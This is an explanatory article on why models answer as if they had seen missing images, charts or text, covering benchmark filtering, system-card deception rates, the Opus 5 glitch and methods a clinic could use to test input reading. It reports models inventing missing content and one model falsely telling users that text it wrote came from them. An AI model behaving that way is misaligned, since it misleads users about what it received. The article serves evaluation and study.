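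One can correct for this by subtracting the expected guessing score from both accuracies. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 877 of 2,000 questions correctly without images (43.85%) and scored 65.5% with them, a ratio of 0.67. Subtracting 20 points from each leaves 23.85 and 45.5, and the ratio falls to 0.52.

The table repeats this calculation for three models on three of the tests. MicroVQA asks about microscope images and MMMU-Pro covers university subjects. Guessing would score 20% on average on the first two tests and 25% on MMMU-Pro.

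| Test | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
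| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The average of the nine ratios falls from 0.63 to 0.47. The figures also contradict the study's conclusion that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images, and the images added 39.9 points. Its gain on MicroVQA was also greater than its accuracy without images.

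Still, luck can't explain most of the accuracy without images. On 2,000 five-option questions, a model that guessed would almost never score above 23%, but GPT-5.1 scored nearly 44%. The models must have used general knowledge, clues in the wording or answers they remembered from training. MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer, and the three models still got 45% to 50% right. Naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, so it may have learned something specific to those tests.

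These scores are weaker evidence that the models behaved as if they could see something, because the multiple-choice prompts required the model to select exactly one answer. A model that detected the missing image would still have had to choose a letter. Phantom-0 had no such rule, so it is the better test of whether a model will report that the image is missing.

### A model trained without any X-rays

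The researchers tested how well a model could answer using only clues in the text. They fine-tuned a small text-only Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test on chest X-rays, with every image removed. On unseen test questions, it beat all the leading image models in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

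The model had trained on 100,000 of the test's own questions and answers, which the radiologists had not studied, so it could learn which answers the test's writers tended to make correct. For example, if most X-rays in a test show no collapsed lung, "no" is usually the right answer to a question about whether a lung has collapsed. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence of skill at reading X-rays. The leading models had not gone through this training, so the result doesn't show that they used the same clues.

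### Telling the model that the image is missing

Test designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model there is no image and asking it to guess. The Stanford researchers compared this method with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 1,000 comparisons.

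They conclude that a model works in two ways. It uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if it had an image, and reasons more cautiously from the visible text when it is told that the image is missing. This is possible, but the prompt that instructed the model to guess also required a written reason for its choice, so the prompts differed in more than one way. A model told that the image is missing may also decline to answer more often, and refusals count as errors. Repeating the comparison with both prompts requiring a reason, and counting refusals separately, would help distinguish these explanations.

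Whatever the cause, the guessing method finds fewer of the questions that a model can answer without the image, so a test designer who relies on it will leave too many of those questions in the test.

### Removing questions that need no image

The researchers' remedy, B-Clean, first gives each model the whole test without the images and without mentioning that they are missing. It then removes every question that at least one model answered correctly, and the models answer the remaining questions with the images. B-Clean removed about three quarters of each test when used with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

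| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with images | Gemini 3 Pro, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removes many questions because of lucky guesses. A random guess among five options is wrong 80% of the time, so three independent guesses are all wrong 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. At least one guess would be right on the other 49% of questions, and B-Clean would remove them even if every question required the image.

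A simple calculation can separate lucky guesses from real clues in the text. Suppose at least one of the three models can work out the answer from the text for a share *s* of the questions, and all three guess on the rest. The filter then removes *s* + 0.49 × (1 − *s*) of the test. It removed 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM, so *s* is about 0.5. By this estimate, about half the questions were answerable without the image, and the filter removed another quarter of the test because of lucky guesses. The same calculation gives about 55% answerable questions for MicroVQA and, with four options per question, about 41% for MMMU-Pro. These estimates are rough, because a clue may only improve a model's odds of answering correctly.

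But GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which lucky guesses can't explain. Questions that a model guesses correctly by luck are no easier than others once it has the image, so removing them should leave the score about the same. The fall must come from removing questions that the text helped the model answer.

The new score, 15.4%, is below the 20% expected from guessing. This can happen because the filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the image. If it ignored the images and gave the same answers again, it would score zero. The result is therefore consistent with a model that gets little information from microscope images. However, the remaining questions may be harder in other ways, and some may have mistakes in their answer keys. A question with a wrong key is likely to pass the filter, because the models rarely choose the "correct" option,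 and it then lowers their scores again. The score is therefore not a fair measure of how well GPT-5.1 interprets microscope images.

On MMMU-Pro, by contrast, all three models scored between 67% and 73% on questions that none of them had answered correctly without images, so they must have used the images.

The ranking of the models changed on two of the three tests, which the researchers attribute partly to inflated scores on the original versions. But either change could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by only about five questions on the filtered MMMU-Pro, and GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro by only about ten on MedXpertQA-MM.

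### OpenAI's tests with missing charts

OpenAI ran a similar test for its GPT-5 system card, a safety report published in August 2025. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured how often the models gave what it calls a deceptive answer. The rate was 87% for o3, an earlier model, and 9% for GPT-5 with thinking on. (OpenAI's definition of deception covers any reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model intended to mislead.)

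Training probably explains much of the improvement. OpenAI had removed important content from users' requests or given GPT-5 broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete the task. The rate of deceptive answers with a broken web browsing tool fell from 61% to 11%.

The 9% is hard to compare with the Stanford average of over 60%, which covers several models, some with little or no thinking. The questions also differ. A question about the third line in a chart is impossible to answer without the chart, but a model can give a plausible answer about a bird or a painting it hasn't seen. OpenAI counted deceptive answers, while the Stanford judge counted every answer that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. GPT-5's training also included requests much like those in OpenAI's test, so it may have learned to handle that kind of request better than other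 kinds.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, shows how much such rates can vary even within one company's tests. It repeats the test with missing charts, this time counting how often the model attempts an answer. Some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer".

| Deception rate | GPT-5.1, thinking on | GPT-5.2, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
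| Missing charts, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing charts, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritised following the output rules. If a prompt allows only an integer, the model has to break the rule to say that the chart is missing. This accounts for the difference between 88.8% and 54.0%, but not for the rest of the increase. With lenient rules, GPT-5.2 still attempted an answer much more often than GPT-5.1, whose rate was almost the same under both kinds of rule.

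GPT-5.2 also improved greatly on real conversations but got worse on this test, so an overall deception rate can hide a serious weakness with missing images, particularly if few conversations involve a missing image. The strict condition is realistic because programs that call a model often require a single number or a fixed format. A developer can avoid the conflict by choosing a format that allows a value for missing data.

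OpenAI's later reports emphasize ordinary use more. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception by having the new model write replies to a representative sample of past conversations. It gives no rate for missing charts, though it reports that GPT-5.4 was worse at asking for missing information in health conversations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also uses simulated conversations and has no section on missing images. In a sample of ordinary conversations, images are missing only as often as in real use, so the result is little evidence of what the model does when one is missing.

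Anthropic has tested more broadly how models respond to missing content, under the name "input hallucination". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, and another 500 that required tools the model did not have. Mythos Preview handled 93.8% of the prompts with missing content correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 91.8%, a difference that could be chance. On the prompts that required missing tools, Mythos Preview scored 84.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 89.5%.

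Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, lists input hallucination as one of eight measures of misleading behaviour in an automated audit. Its chapter on honesty includes no separate test with missing attachments. On 27 July, users were posting examples of Opus 5 making up the contents of missing text.

### The text that was not below

The best-known prompt was "see the below" followed by a dash and nothing else. Opus 5 often invented the missing text, which might be a story, a conversation or a message from a troubled user. According to the forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, when users asked why it had written this, the model consistently said the text came from their own message. Users therefore could not check what the model had received by asking it. Small additions to the prompt changed what the model invented. For example, "see the math proof below" produced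 a weak proof.

How often this happened depended on the setup. One commenter got invented text about 70% of the time with low or medium thinking. Another got none in more than 30 attempts in the chat app with the memory feature off, but did get it through Anthropic's programming interface.

*What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) describes several hundred replies to this prompt and its variants. In the first, Claude correctly said that no file, text or image had arrived. The same message, sent a second time, produced a biography of Nicholls's late father, a science fiction critic. Many later replies mentioned Nicholls's relatives, colleagues and research, because the app adds saved notes about the user to the prompt. Such familiar details can make an invented text look like one the user really sent.

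Some users feared that the replies contained other people's private messages. Nicholls considers this very unlikely because the supposed user messages were full of Claude's favourite phrases and details from Nicholls's own life. Training also exposes a model to many examples of user messages, so it can write a new one without copying any particular person's.

### Testing the behaviour 649 times

The most systematic test is in a blog post, Austin’s Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026). The blogger had Claude run 649 calls to Opus 5 through Amazon's cloud service and another 720 through Anthropic's own. These calls did not use "see the below". Most sent only punctuation or an unfinished piece of a document, so the results may not explain every feature of the original prompt.

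One set of 72 calls compared about 15 short messages. The results for six of them were:

| Message | Average length of reply in tokens |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `___` | 666 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `-` | 91 |
| `hi` | 34 |

The messages that got long replies have a meaning in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. Three hyphens draw a horizontal line and two hash signs begin a heading, but one or two hyphens do neither. Opus 5 often answered these Markdown messages with a whole story, essay or technical document. The order within the top three is unreliable, because each message was sent only about five times and the replies varied widely in length. Ten identical messages of three hyphens produced replies of between 17 and 4,867 tokens.

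Some replies began in the middle of a word. The serving software might have been leaking part of its chat template, or the model might have been continuing the user's text. To find out which, the blogger sent the first lines of a web page's settings, ending in "layout: post". Some replies began with "_id:" or "_title:", which turned the last word into "post_id:" or "post_title:". A fixed piece of leaked template would not fit the user's last word like this.

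Opus 5's response to incomplete text depended on the text's form. When the message was "The quick brown fo", the model pointed out in all 12 attempts that it had been cut off, but it continued a title that broke off inside a block of document settings.

Adding instructions before the three hyphens made a large difference on Anthropic's service:

| Instructions before the message | Replies that were invented documents |
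|---|---|
| None | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", thinking off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", thinking on | 1 of 12 |
| A sentence saying that the model is chatting with a user | 0 of 24 |

There were no failures in 24 attempts, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 12%, but it is clearly far below the rate without instructions. Thinking alone did not help. When the model could think but had no instructions, 10 of 12 replies were still documents. Developers who call the model directly can therefore reduce the problem by adding one sentence of instructions.

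### Competing explanations

The results fit the idea that Opus 5 sometimes fails to detect where the user's message ends and continues the text, as a base model does before it is trained to follow instructions. An unfinished document with no question may bring back this earlier behaviour, whereas a sentence about a chat with a user signals that a reply should follow.

This would also explain why the model attributes its own text to the user. In two of the blog's tests, Opus 5 wrote part of a message, then began reasoning about it as if a user had sent it. One message was about learning to make mooncakes for a grandmother, and the model then gave the imaginary user advice on the dough.

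Kimi K2 also continued conversations as plain text when vLLM left out the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Nobody has found such an omission for Opus 5, and the model behaved the same way on Amazon's service as on Anthropic's. The "post_id" test rules out a leaked template as the source of those words, but not a fault in how the software marks the end of a message. Anthropic could check for one by examining the exact tokens the model received, but it had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote. The original prompt largely stopped working on Opus 5 after 2 August, possibly because Anthropic had changed something.

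Commenters on the forum post proposed two other explanations. One was that the dash resembles a marker between documents in the training data, so the model starts a new document after it. The other was that the invented text comes from safety training, because so much of it concerns mental illness, flattery and attempts to bypass the model's rules. But people tend to share the most disturbing replies, and Nicholls's saved notes were about research on delusions linked to AI, so these subjects may be overrepresented in the published examples.

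Nobody has shown that a glitch token causes the behaviour, and several different punctuation marks produce similar results. Given the same three hyphens, the model invented a document in most attempts without instructions, but in none of 24 attempts with a sentence about the chat. That sentence would not train an untrained embedding, although it might make the model rely on the token less. A more direct test would be to ask Opus 5 to copy the dash and the hyphens exactly, with and without that sentence.

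## Why average scores miss these failures, and how to test whether the input was read

In this invented example, a clinic uses a language model to extract doses and dates from patient records. Each record lists about ten drugs by code, with the dose of each and the date the patient received it. Given one code and the date of the patient's visit, the model has to find the code in the record and return the dose and date listed with it. Most records use current codes such as "AMOX500". About one in 50 comes from an older system, with codes such as "qZt0417kx" that the tokeniser splits into unfamiliar pieces. In a test on 1,000 records, the model gets 89.1% right.

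### How an average hides a rare failure

The same result looks quite different when the clinic separates the two kinds of code:

| Records (invented) | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current codes | 980 | 882 | 90% |
| Old codes | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 891 | 89.1% |

The overall score is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 45% = 89.1%. If the model handled old codes as well as current ones, it would score 90%, so getting more than half of the old records wrong lowers the overall score by only 0.9 points. A score of 90% on 1,000 records has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so the clinic could not distinguish this drop from chance variation.

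The average can even rise while the failure gets worse. Suppose an update raises accuracy on current codes to 91% and lowers it to zero on old ones. The overall score becomes 89.2%, and the update looks like a slight improvement.

Averages on real benchmarks also hide these failures, which is why repairing most of a model's glitch tokens barely changed its average on four tests. On SyntaxBench, by Larni and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 81.8% over six tasks but scored only 6.75% on finding text between two character positions.

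### Right answers without the data

Even the 45% may overstate how well the model reads the records. If 40% of the clinic's patients receive the standard dose on the day of their visit, a model that always answered with the standard dose would be right 40% of the time without reading the record.

Kaushik and Lipton found this kind of shortcut in several reading tests. They replaced the passages or the questions with random material and trained models on the altered data. In a test that removes a preposition from a children's story, one model chose the missing word correctly 55.2% of the time with the preceding 20 sentences and 56.9% without them. SQuAD, where the model marks its answer in a paragraph, did not have this weakness. Without a usable paragraph, the score for overlap with the correct words fell from 79.1% to 4.0%.

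Even when a test uses long documents, models can still answer some questions without seeing the text. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test with long texts, reports an average accuracy of 73% with the document and 31% without it. Without the document, the model correctly gave 2030 as the date for a well-known malaria target. But when asked how many obstacles the text described, it answered "many" instead of "two".

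A single score doesn't show how much a model got from its input. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the example of two systems that both score 60% with the relevant text. If one scores 10% without the text and the other 50%, the first gained 50 points from it and the second gained 10.

### Checking what arrives and what the model can copy

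Twenty records with old codes are too few to investigate the failure. Nine right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from 26% to 66%, by the Wilson interval. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for its accuracies. The clinic therefore collects 300 records with old codes and 300 with current ones. The model gets 135 of the old records right, which is again 45%, but the range narrows to between 39% and 51%.

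The first step is to inspect the exact prompt that reaches the model, after the software has added its template, and the tokens the tokeniser splits it into. The team checks that the whole record is there, that every special marker is in place, and that decoding the tokens restores the original codes. This would have exposed the missing markers in Kimi K2's prompts on vLLM. The team also keeps the prompt's layout fixed, since a different separator between examples can change a score by tens of points. Users of closed models can usually inspect only the text they send, because the provider adds its own markers afterwards. Even when the prompt is correct, inspecting it doesn't show what the model does with it.

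Next, the team asks the model to copy each code and its line from the record, and a program compares the copy with the original character by character. This detects glitch tokens, swapped digits and skipped lines. The model copies 92% of the old codes correctly, so copying errors can't explain why it gets 55% of the answers wrong.

The copying has to happen in a separate conversation. If the model writes out the line before answering, it can read its own copy, which may be easier than the original, as it was for GPT-3.5 with long numbers. Copying the line first may be a useful remedy, but it would hide the failure the clinic is looking for.

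### Asking for details that nobody could guess

The model may copy a line perfectly when told to and still not use it when answering a question. To test this without letting the model fall back on the standard dose, the team adds a random six-digit batch number to every line of each record and asks for the batch number that goes with a given code. A blind guess would be right one time in a million, and picking one of the ten lines at random would be right one time in ten. The model gives the correct number for 93% of current codes and 11% of old ones, so it is hardly better than chance at finding the line with an old code.

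Several recent benchmarks use invented material for the same reason. CL-Bench includes legal systems for fictional countries, programming languages that don't exist, and altered versions of real definitions and events. Each text takes experts about 20 hours. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), GPT-5.1 solved under 1% of the tasks without the text. Generating the documents from a list of known facts takes less work, and a program can then score the answers exactly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) builds on this approach.

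A test with real documents can instead leave out the questions that models answer from memory. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, gave three models all 1,604 questions without any file and removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. This rule is more lenient than B-Clean's, which removes a question if even one model answers it correctly. The filter may also have missed some questions, because the prompt told the models to use prior knowledge and to abstain if unsure. Such instructions can lower scores, and may have done so for GPT-5.1 without images.

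A wrong answer to an unguessable question is harder to interpret than a right one, because the model may have read the text but failed at the reasoning. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) therefore requires that models can solve each task when the text is short and can't solve it without the text. Finding a batch number tests only lookup, so a model that passes may still make mistakes when it has to compare two doses or calculate the number of days between them.

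### Changing the form and keeping the meaning

A model that reads its input should give the same answer when only the form of the input changes. The team replaces each old code with the equivalent current code, in both the record and the request, and changes nothing else. Accuracy on these 300 records rises from 45% to 88%, so the form of the codes must cause most of the errors.

This test is valid only if the changed input means the same as the original. Changing "4 March 2026" to "2026-03-04" preserves the meaning, but an American reader would take "04/03/2026" to mean 3 April.

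The questions should also require the same kind of answer as the real task. When Ghosh and Jyothi divided prompts into different tokens at random, the scores of all three of their models fell more on a reading test with short written answers than on one with multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B's score fell 12.0% on the written test and 6.7% on the multiple-choice test, and Gemma-3-12B's fell 14.7% and 7.4%. The two tests also use different texts and languages, so the kind of answer may not explain the whole difference. Still, the clinic's model has to write out a dose, so a multiple-choice test might make it look more reliable than it is.

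A model that ignores the record and always returns the standard dose passes a stability test perfectly, because its answer is the same however the clinic writes the record.

### Changing a decisive fact and keeping the form

To close that loophole, the team changes the dose on the relevant line from the standard 500 mg to 350 mg and asks the same question again. The answer should change to 350 mg. As a control, they instead change the dose of a different drug, which should leave the answer at 500 mg. The model correctly switches to 350 mg in 90% of the records with current codes, but in only 9% with old codes. In most of the remaining old-code records, it answers 500 mg both times.

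In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger used this method to settle a dispute about the question-only results. Critics had taken high scores on part of the input as a sign that models trained on such tests ignore the rest. In the study, RoBERTa, an early language model, had to judge whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open a second. A version that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, and one that saw both was right 91%.

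They then took pairs that a simple model had judged correctly and rewrote the first sentence to change the right answer. In one pair, the first sentence described a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the second said that she was riding it in a desert. In the rewritten first sentence, the ox carried her through the Sahara, which made the second sentence true. The full model was right on 73% of 300 such pairs, so it had learned to use the first sentence even though it could often have done without it. Srikanth and Rudinger say that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it fell to 42% when the correct answer changed from "leaves open" to "supports". They conclude that success on partial input is a warning sign but can't prove that a model ignores the rest. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and found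 that some models rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

The closest recent precedent for the clinic is a test with tables in *The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026). Wang and Liu built two versions of a football database, one with real facts and one with capitals, stadiums, players' nationalities and similar details swapped. They asked 214 matched questions about each version without telling the models which one they had received. The table shows three models' accuracy on the real and changed data.

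| Model | Look up one value | Look up a value across tables | Compare, count or order values across tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98% → 100% | 95% → 89% | 95% → 89% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% → 100% | 95% → 85% | 77% → 58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98% → 97% | 90% → 70% | 66% → 55% |

All three models could read a changed value from a single table, but they did worse when they had to combine several tables of changed data. The clinic should therefore run the test on the actual task as well as on a simple lookup. Wang and Liu think the models relied on what they remembered, and many of the models' explanations referred to real-world facts. Wang and Liu have not yet counted how many of the wrong answers matched the original database.

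Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did that count for documents in *MemoReason*. They replaced the names, numbers and dates in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, making ten versions of each. All nine models they tested did worse on the invented versions. Accuracy fell from 95.67% to 92.30% even for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which therefore made nearly 1.8 times as many errors. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the original fact, so familiar content evidently helped the models in some way other than by supplying the answer.

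Unfamiliar names alone don't explain the drop. Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions whose answers changed but only 1.7 on those whose answers stayed the same, although both sets used invented names. Tokenisation might still contribute, since a tokeniser probably splits an invented name into less familiar pieces than "Apollo".

Changing facts in a document takes a lot of work because totals must still add up and events must stay in order. Tighidet and colleagues had a model draft the questions and answers, but people had to correct almost half of them, and the work took about 200 hours in all. They also stress that the two versions must match. An earlier benchmark used different questions for its real and invented texts, so differences in difficulty could explain the gap it found.

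Letting a model write the changes without supervision is risky. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models had to make a small change to a medical case so that a different, specified answer became correct. They succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts. The most common failure was a plausible change that did not alter the correct answer. If such a case got into the clinic's test, a model that correctly kept its answer would appear to have ignored the change.

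*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses two copies of a document that differ in one fact, and gives that fact an invented value in each copy so that the model cannot answer from memory. The clinic could use 350 mg in one copy and 425 mg in the other, which would make the standard dose wrong in both.

### Removing the data

The team now sends the same requests without the record, and the model should say that the record is missing. In a harder version, the team deletes only the line with the requested code, and the model should say that the code is not in the record. The output format must allow such answers, unlike the strict rules in OpenAI's test with missing charts. A third version attaches another patient's record, much as *Encode Once, Answer Many* swaps in the wrong document.

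Removing the input detects invented answers, but a model that always flags a missing record may still misread the ones it gets. If a model answers without the input, testers can still compare its range of answers in the two conditions, as Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage*, the Stanford study of missing images. If the two ranges hardly differ, the model isn't basing its answers on the input.

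Removing everything except the decisive passage helps locate the fault. Xia compares the scores of the same model on the same questions with no text, with the whole text, with passages chosen by a search program, and with only the passages that contain the answer. The share of the possible benefit that a model obtains from the whole text is:

share = (score with whole text − score with no text) ÷ (score with decisive passage − score with no text)

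For the clinic, the team tells the model to guess when there is no record, so that it gets a score for that condition too:

| Codes (invented) | No record | Whole record | Relevant line only | Share obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 40% | 90% | 95% | 50 ÷ 55 = 91% |
| Old | 40% | 45% | 85% | 5 ÷ 45 = 11% |

When the model receives only the relevant line, it reads the dose and date correctly in 85% of the old records, so its main difficulty is matching the code in the request to the right one of ten lines. Converting old codes to current ones before they reach the model is therefore a sensible remedy.

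The formula is meaningless if the decisive passage doesn't improve the score, and its result is unstable if the improvement is small. Xia therefore recommends publishing the separate scores as well. In his artificial tests, five open models benefited less from the same passage when it was part of a long text.

### Why one test is not enough

The following imaginary models each have a different fault, and none of the four tests exposes every one of them.

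| Model's fault | Copies the code? | Same answer in a new form? | Follows a changed dose? | Reports a missing record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the standard dose | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Knows what a code means but can't spell it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads records well but invents missing ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads only one style of date | Yes | No | Yes, in that style | Yes |

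Real models come close to some of these. A copying test alone would have underrated GPT-5, which apparently got the gist of an Abkhaz word that it could not repeat, and overrated Llama-3.1-8B, which could repeat words in single letters without reliably noticing misspellings.

The team should also report results separately for each kind of input, or the average will again hide failures. It should choose the categories before it sees the scores. Useful categories include the source of the record, its language and length, the number of tokens in the code, and whether the code contains a known glitch token. The clinic deliberately collected extra old records, so it must weight them at their real share of 2% when it calculates an overall score.

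Testing more categories also makes a false alarm more likely. If a team tests 20 categories at the usual 5% level and none really differs from the rest, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference. A simple correction, which Larni and colleagues used, is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons.

### Comparing results on the same records

Some differences are too large to need a statistical test, such as 45% against 88%. Smaller ones do. Suppose the team writes the dates in 200 records in two styles, and the model is right 90% of the time with one style and 84% with the other. Because the records are the same, the team can see how the answer to each one changed:

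| (invented) | "2026-03-04": right | "2026-03-04": wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 March 2026": right | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| "4 March 2026": wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

In 172 records the style made no difference. The evidence lies in the other 28, of which 20 favour the first style and 8 the second. If style didn't matter, these 28 should split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far they depart from an even split. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the usual version is:

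χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (12 − 1)² ÷ 28 = 4.32

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Here the probability is about 4%, so the date style probably matters.

If the team treated the two scores as coming from different sets of records, the probability would be about 7%, and the team might dismiss the difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) estimate in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that, when a model is compared with a compressed version of itself, ignoring the pairing typically makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. By pairing the answers, they could confirm that a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B was worse even though its accuracy was only 0.79 points lower.

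The two overall scores are not enough for this calculation. If 30 of the 200 records had favoured the first style and 18 the second, the scores could still have been 90% and 84%, but χ² would have been 121 ÷ 48 = 2.52, which is too low to rule out chance. Researchers should therefore publish the counts of changed answers, or the answers themselves.

When few answers differ, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) does for fewer than 25. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, in which a new method fixes eight errors and introduces one. The chance that nine coin tosses split at least as unevenly as eight to one is 2 × (9 + 1) ÷ 2⁹, or about 3.9%.

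The same reasoning applies to the results with football tables. On the 74 hardest questions, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had 70 right with real data and 66 with changed data. Even if all the differences went one way, a split of four to nothing would occur by chance 12.5% of the time, so this drop could be chance. GPT-5.4-Mini fell from 57 right to 43, which is significant unless more than 42 of its 74 results changed, and that is unlikely. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes two models that differed on 241 questions, with one model ahead by a single question. Confirming a lead that small would take about 2.4 million questions.

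McNemar's test shows whether two sets of results differ, but not why. Kübler and colleagues point out that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even with random sampling turned off, because of rounding errors that depend on the hardware and on which other requests the model is handling at the same time. The clinic should therefore also run one version of the records twice and count how many answers change.

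### What a clean result proves

In the removal test, the team takes the record out of 300 requests with current codes, and the model reports it missing every time. The model could still sometimes invent a record. If it did so in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 1% for 300 trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model invents a record in less than about 1% of these cases. If 2,000 uploads fail in a year, that still allows for up to about 20 invented answers.

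*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It applies only when there are no failures. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that a trial did not observe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that researchers must also ask how thoroughly the trial looked for those effects. The clinic could also miss failures if it uses a program that searches replies for the word "missing". The program would count "No doses are missing; the patient received 500 mg" as a success, so someone should read a sample of the replies.

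The trials must also be independent. Ten questions about each of 30 records are not 300 independent trials, because a model that misreads a record may get all ten questions about it wrong. Tighidet and colleagues allow for this by treating each document and its questions as one unit when they calculate margins of error.

The limit applies only to the kind of input in the test. All 300 of these requests had current codes, so they set no limit on the failure rate for old ones. A random sample of 300 requests would not help much, since only about six would have old codes. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but by the exact formula, six clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. To get the limit for old codes down to 1%, the clinic needs 300 clean trials with old codes.
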